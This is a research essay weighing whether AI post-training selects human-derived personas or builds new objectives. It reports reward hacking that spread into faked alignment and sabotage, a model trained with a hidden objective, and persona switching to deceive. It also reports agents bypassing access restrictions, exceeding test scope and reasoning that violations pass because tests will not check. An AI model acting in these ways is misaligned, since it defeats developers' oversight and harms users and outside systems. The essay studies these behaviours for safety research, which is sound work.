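Training on many tasks can change the result. Knowing how to repair a database may not help with a geometry problem, but asking what the grader rewards could help with both. Suppose that each task adds 0.5 to the natural logarithm of the odds of reward-seeking before task-specific skills become equally useful, and that these gains carry over fully from task to task. If reward-seeking starts at one in a thousand, it then takes 14 tasks to become as likely as not. If it starts at one in a million, it takes 28. If the gains don't carry over, reward-seeking stays rare on every task.

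These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the gaps or the transfer in a large training run. The argument holds only if thinking about the grader earns more reward than trying to do the task well, which may not be true where the checks are sound. But researchers have already seen models begin to reason about reward without being trained to, so the starting probability of such reasoning isn't always negligible.

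Either selection or construction could explain a model that thought about reward constantly. Human writing contains many students who work only for the grade and employees who manipulate their targets, and it now includes a lot of discussion of AIs that do the same. Reward-seeking could be an existing persona that training has made more common. A model that pursued reward under every persona it adopted, including those with no reason to care about it, would be better evidence that training had built a new objective.

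### Reward hacking in real training tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the developers wanted, for example by making a program exit before its tests can fail. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied its effects in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a pretrained model about possible hacks, either in synthetic documents or in prompts, and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its own models. The model learned to hack, and it also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned, and attempt sabotage when working as a coding agent.

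Most experiments on emergent misalignment train a model to imitate bad answers. Here nobody wrote bad answers for the model to imitate, and the misbehaviour still spread, so the effect doesn't depend on imitation. A remedy similar to the one for imitation also worked. When the training prompts presented hacking as acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. If reward had built a general drive to do harm, it is hard to see why changing what the hacking implied would have removed it. The result therefore favours selection, in which reward teaches the hack and the model takes on the sort of character that hacking implies.

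Ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts then made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. This pattern is harder to describe as one character. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats it as an example of a motive tied to a context. A mixture of personas with different weights in each context could produce the same behavior, and so could a crude router. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know whether the switching itself served any purpose.

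### A hidden objective made on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues deliberately gave a model a hidden objective. They trained it on documents about supposed flaws in the reward models that score AI assistants, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting.

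This comes close to a real objective, because the model found new ways to satisfy the same aim. The case also shows that an aim can be hard to notice in ordinary use. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective, using methods that included searching the training data and examining the model's internal features.

However, the experiment is seriously limited as evidence that training builds new objectives. Its documents described what AI assistants of this kind do, so the model could have learned the aim as a fact about the Assistant's character, just as another model learned that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers therefore seem to have built the new objective into a persona. The experiment shows that researchers can deliberately train an unfamiliar aim into a model, but it leaves open whether reward alone would produce an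 aim that isn't part of any character.

### Deception without a liar

In the Alice and Bob example, the model could deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics by simulating an Alice who lies or by switching to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If it switches, the aim of hiding that knowledge could belong to neither character. Both solutions earn the same reward, so the outcome depends on which is easier to reach from the pretrained model.

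Existing results suggest that models could learn to switch fairly easily. They readily learn to adopt a 19th-century persona for one named user, or to identify as Hitler only in a particular answer format. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model learned from right-or-wrong scores alone when to switch methods. But in each case the researchers had chosen the cue or supplied the alternatives, and it is uncertain whether a long training run would produce a deceptive switch on its own.

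Two tests should help distinguish these solutions. Researchers could mention the 2024 Olympics and then ask who won the men's football World Cup in 2022. A lying Alice would still know that it was Argentina, but Bob wouldn't. They could also measure the direction that tracks deception in the model's activations. It should be active when Alice lies and inactive when Bob answers, although both give the user the same false impression. Researchers would want to run both tests, because the model might switch to Bob only for its final answer about the Games and still name Argentina when asked about the World Cup.

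Even a confirmed switch might be only a habit. To find out, researchers could teach Bob about the 2024 Games and give the model no further reward. If the model then answered the question, it had no aim beyond the switch. If it turned to someone who never follows sport, or found a reason to change the subject, the system as a whole would have the objective of concealing what it knows. The test must exclude further training because another round of rewards could itself produce a replacement for Bob, and the finished model might still have only a new habit.

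### How anyone would notice

Marks, Lindsey and Olah ask how researchers would notice agency outside the personas if it emerged. Their impression is that personas remained as good a guide during 2025, while post-training grew. This is some evidence against new objectives, because a strong tendency to build them might have shown by then. But the impression is based mostly on situations in which a router and a sincere assistant would act alike.

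Critics of the persona view expect it to fail as models improve. They argue that once a model reasons better than anyone whose writing it was trained on, imitating people no longer improves its performance, so reinforcement learning will weaken the mechanisms that simulate people and strengthen whatever replaces them. Defenders reply that the replacement is skill at reasoning. Each task sets a different goal, and training rewards the model for serving whichever goal it is given, so they don't think training favors a model with a goal of its own.

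The reply is convincing as long as the rewards are sound. If they are flawed, every task does have something in common with the others, because training reinforces high-scoring behavior whether or not the work is good. The answer then depends on how often developers reward the wrong thing, and on whether a model learns a separate trick for each flaw or one aim that covers them all.

Some critics also cite reasoning that becomes hard to read under heavy training, since no human character thinks that way. *The persona selection model* leaves open whether it predicts this. The reasoning should stay readable if the model treats it as the Assistant's thoughts, but not necessarily if the model treats it as scratch work for producing the Assistant. Unreadable reasoning would therefore show that training had moved the reasoning away from human writing, but not that the model had a new goal.

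Training could also gradually change what the Assistant itself wants, without creating a rival to it inside the system. Some forecasters expect a model to start by seeking approval, information or resources because these help it serve users. Working out each time why they help takes effort, and training rarely penalizes a model for skipping that step. The model may therefore stop considering the reason but keep seeking these things, until it wants approval for its own sake.

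Such a change would be easy to miss because every version would resemble the one before it. Researchers could look for it by testing versions from throughout a long run on cases where the old purpose and the new aim conflict, such as when an answer would please a user but harm them. If later versions increasingly chose approval while still predicting the harm correctly, the aim of winning approval would no longer depend on the purpose of helping the user. For the largest commercial models, only the developers have the intermediate versions needed for this comparison.

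## What released assistants do

Outsiders can't follow a commercial assistant through its training, but they can watch how the finished product behaves. If post-training selects a persona, assistants should sometimes show traits that nobody trained into them but that people or fictional AIs have. If it builds new objectives, assistants should sometimes work towards outcomes that none of their personas would want.

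### Human slips

When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained how "our ancestors" evolved and referred to "our biology". *The persona selection model* lists stranger errors of this kind. OpenAI's o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and made mistakes while doing so, such as miscopying a number that ran onto a second line of the screen. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and a red tie.

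Selection predicts such slips, because a character adapted from human ones will probably keep some details that don't fit an AI. Construction allows them but doesn't predict them. A system with new goals would still have learned to write from human text, and "our ancestors" is the usual wording in articles about diet. Training might also have rewarded o3's claim to have run code, if raters liked answers that seemed well checked. It's harder to see why training would have rewarded the miscopied number or the tie.

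Assistants also use emotional language. Claude models express joy when they fix a difficult bug, and distress when users keep asking for harmful content. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning and decisions seemed to get worse when it did. Marks, Lindsey and Olah know of nothing in Claude's post-training that would directly reward such language.

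The panic is the most useful of these examples because it seems to have hurt the model's play, and training that rewarded only results should weaken such a trait. On the selection account, the trait persists because it comes with a humanlike character that is useful overall. Claude 3.5 Haiku provides some support for this, since an internal feature that responds to stories about people panicking also responded when the model faced a threat of shutdown.

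Other mistakes don't look human. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, but it began its answer with "No", then reversed itself and apologised. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to combine two beliefs about the Assistant: that it is knowledgeable, and that it says no to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks. This explanation seems strained, and a habit of starting with "No" would explain the answer without involving a character. But a habit isn't an objective, so the mistake doesn't support the view that fine-tuning builds new objectives.

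Some commentators think GPT-4o is a better candidate for a model in which fine-tuning built a new objective. It drew some users into relationships that these commentators call parasitic. They doubt that the pretraining text contains anything quite like this, and suspect that the model learned how to keep people engaged during post-training. But flatterers and cult leaders in fiction and history behave in much the same way, so the pretraining text may have contained characters for GPT-4o to draw on.

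### The paperclip completion

When Claude Opus 4 had to explain what made it different from other AI assistants, researchers started its private reasoning with words about a secret goal. The model named paperclips as the goal, reasoned that it could hide this by focusing on the user's needs, and then gave the user a harmless answer.

If fine-tuning selects an existing persona, the model should name a stock goal from stories about AI. If it builds a new objective, the model might name something closer to what training rewarded, such as high scores. But after opening words that establish a secret goal, the most likely completion is a cliché, whatever the model's real aims. A model that secretly pursued high scores might also write "making paperclips". The completion is therefore only weak evidence that the model had no other goal, though it is good evidence of where the words came from.

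Marks and colleagues also mention that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make paperclips. This is stronger evidence that fine-tuning selects existing personas, because training has had less time to build new objectives by then. The model has learned that the Assistant is an AI, and it takes the rest of the character from fiction.

### Behaviour outside the chat format

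Post-training consists almost entirely of conversations, and its effects mostly don't seem to extend far beyond them. *The persona selection model* reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual markers of a conversation, it produced what looked like the rest of a programming notebook's metadata, as a base model might. Nasr and colleagues found in 2023 that even within a conversation, asking an assistant to repeat one word many times can eventually make it output something like pretraining text.

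If the whole network had become an agent that used the Assistant as a mask, its goals should show up outside conversations at least occasionally. Marks and colleagues typically see no sign of this and count it as evidence against such an agent. It is much weaker evidence against a router, because a router trained on conversations would have learned when to switch characters for a user and would be inactive in a notebook file.

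The coin-flip experiment is an exception. In it, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred. To write the 50 variants, Marks and colleagues paired each of five tasks that the model had strongly preferred in earlier tests with each of five it had strongly disliked. Every pair had two versions, one with the preferred task on heads and one with it on tails, so a general bias towards the word "heads" can't explain the result.

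In the example with the dice exercise and the poisoned water supply, the preferred result had a probability of 88%, the other result had 1%, and other continuations had the remaining 11%. For the full set, the researchers rescaled the two results' probabilities to add up to 1, which would give the preferred result about 99% in this example.

Marks and colleagues offer three explanations for the bias:

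- The language model itself has taken on preferences that match the Assistant's.
- The model has learned to write stories in which events tend to go the Assistant's way, although no character arranges this.
- The Assistant's traits leak into everything the model writes.

Leakage requires the fewest new mechanisms, and it also fits Claude's refusal to continue a bare document about making anthrax. But fine-tuning that is starting to build a new objective might also produce a preference that shapes events outside the Assistant's control.

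Further experiments could narrow this down. Researchers could put the coin flip in a novel with no AI, where a character called Anna has to do one of the two tasks. The bias should disappear if it depends on a story about the Assistant, and remain if the preferences belong to the network or leak into all the text it generates. Researchers could also write in "tails" themselves and let the model continue the user's message. If the user then often flipped again, cancelled the request or found another way out, the preference would look more like an objective. If the user just asked for the poison script, it would look more like a bias in choosing a single word.

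### A drive to finish the task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude acted on real websites in ways its developers did not intend. Claude worked around access restrictions, submitted a form it should not have, and exploited a software flaw. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the cases significantly less severe than the incidents it reported in July and September, in which models broke into outside systems during security exercises. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5, one of the company's most capable models, went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs in separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

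In its September assessment of the more serious incidents, Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task. It did find that they recklessly kept trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, and that they reasoned in a biased way, interpreting evidence to justify continuing.

Selection can explain this with a familiar character, the contractor who is determined to finish the job and decides that the rules don't quite apply. Construction can explain it at least as naturally, because reinforcement learning rewards finished tasks of every kind and so could build a general drive to finish them, whichever character the model is playing. A system that looks for another route whenever one is closed comes close to having an objective, but a diligent character would do the same, so persistence alone doesn't show where the drive came from.

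The drive to finish a task can give way quite easily. Anthropic replayed moments from Mythos 5's incident and added a reminder of which systems were within the task's limits. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, but only 40% after three further turns of its own activity. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its exercise, failed because of a fault in the test set-up, and tried to give up seven more times. A fixed drive to finish would be unlikely to produce that behavior. The reminder's effect might have faded just because of how text prediction works, since every further step in the transcript is more evidence of a character who carries on.

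Training records give mixed evidence on whether reward built the biased reasoning. If it had, the reasoning should have become more common during reinforcement learning. In Mythos 5, the share of training episodes with mild forms of it fell from 3.4% early to 2.0% late, and in four other models it fell or stayed roughly level. (Anthropic isn't sure how closely these mild forms relate to the severe one in the incident.) But the most common form in Mythos 5's training, found in 42% of the flagged episodes, was to argue that a violation was acceptable because the tests wouldn't check for it. Flawed rewards would strengthen this kind of reasoning about the grader, but a student who works only for the grade reasons the same way, so it could also come from an existing persona.

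Anthropic suspects that reward hacking is the main reason some models try to cross the boundaries of their test environments more than others. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward-hack, which then carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. Reward can apparently strengthen this behaviour, but it may do so by making a rule-breaking character more likely, as it seemed to in the experiments of MacDiarmid and colleagues.

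A more direct test would be to give a model an impossible task while it played someone timid or lazy. If it exceeded its limits as often as it did when playing the Assistant, the drive to do so probably wouldn't belong to any one character.

### Character training that stays narrow

Lindsey (2026), one of the researchers who proposed PSM, wrote in December in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This remark is harder to reconcile with the simple version of the selection account.

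If training examples are evidence about one character, what a model learns about that character in one setting should carry over to others. Someone who is honest in conversation is more likely than most people to be honest when filing a report. Training on archaic bird names did carry over, even changing the number of US states the model gave. The account is harder to defend if training on bird names can make a model answer as if it were in another century, while training aimed directly at a character often changes so little.

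A selectionist could reply that the training examples often fail to distinguish between the remaining candidate personas. If a thoroughly honest character and one who is honest only in conversation would both give the approved answer, training on more such answers will not favour the first. On this view, examples that the two would answer differently should generalise better, as the ethical advice in *Teaching Claude Why* did.

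The other possible reply is that the model weights personas separately in each context. This fits the observations, but it makes PSM harder to use. PSM is useful because people can predict behavior in a new situation by asking what the Assistant would do. If the Assistant may be a different character in each setting, that question has no single answer, and the account needs a rule for determining in advance which settings share a character.

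Poor generalisation doesn't favour the view that fine-tuning builds new objectives, however. An objective has to keep guiding behaviour when circumstances change. Behaviour that changes only in narrow contexts looks more like a collection of separate habits, which neither account treats as central.

### Evidence after the fact

Whether a trait is inherited depends partly on what training rewarded, which outsiders can't check because developers don't publish their post-training data. For example, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's impression that nothing in Claude's training directly rewards distress. Even Anthropic, which searched its own training data, could not find a definitive root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

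The examples are also few and striking. For its September assessment, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found four incidents of that severity. The most extreme cases in a collection that large are a poor guide to ordinary behaviour. The blazer story gives no rate for such claims, and supporters of selection explained it only after it had happened. If assistants never claimed to have bodies, the same supporters could have explained that too, by saying that the model represents the Assistant as an AI.

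Models' written explanations of their behavior can also mislead investigators. In July, Anthropic reported that its models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September, it regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. Written reasoning may also become less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

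Finally, newer models are trained on text about older ones. A future Claude that names paperclips as its secret goal may be repeating what people wrote about Claude Opus 4, and one that expresses distress may be imitating earlier chatbots. This could even make a newly built objective look like an existing persona. Suppose reinforcement learning gave one assistant a new aim, and people discussed its odd behaviour online. The next base model would learn the aim from those discussions as a trait of AI assistants. Anyone who found it in that base model might conclude that it had come from human characters.
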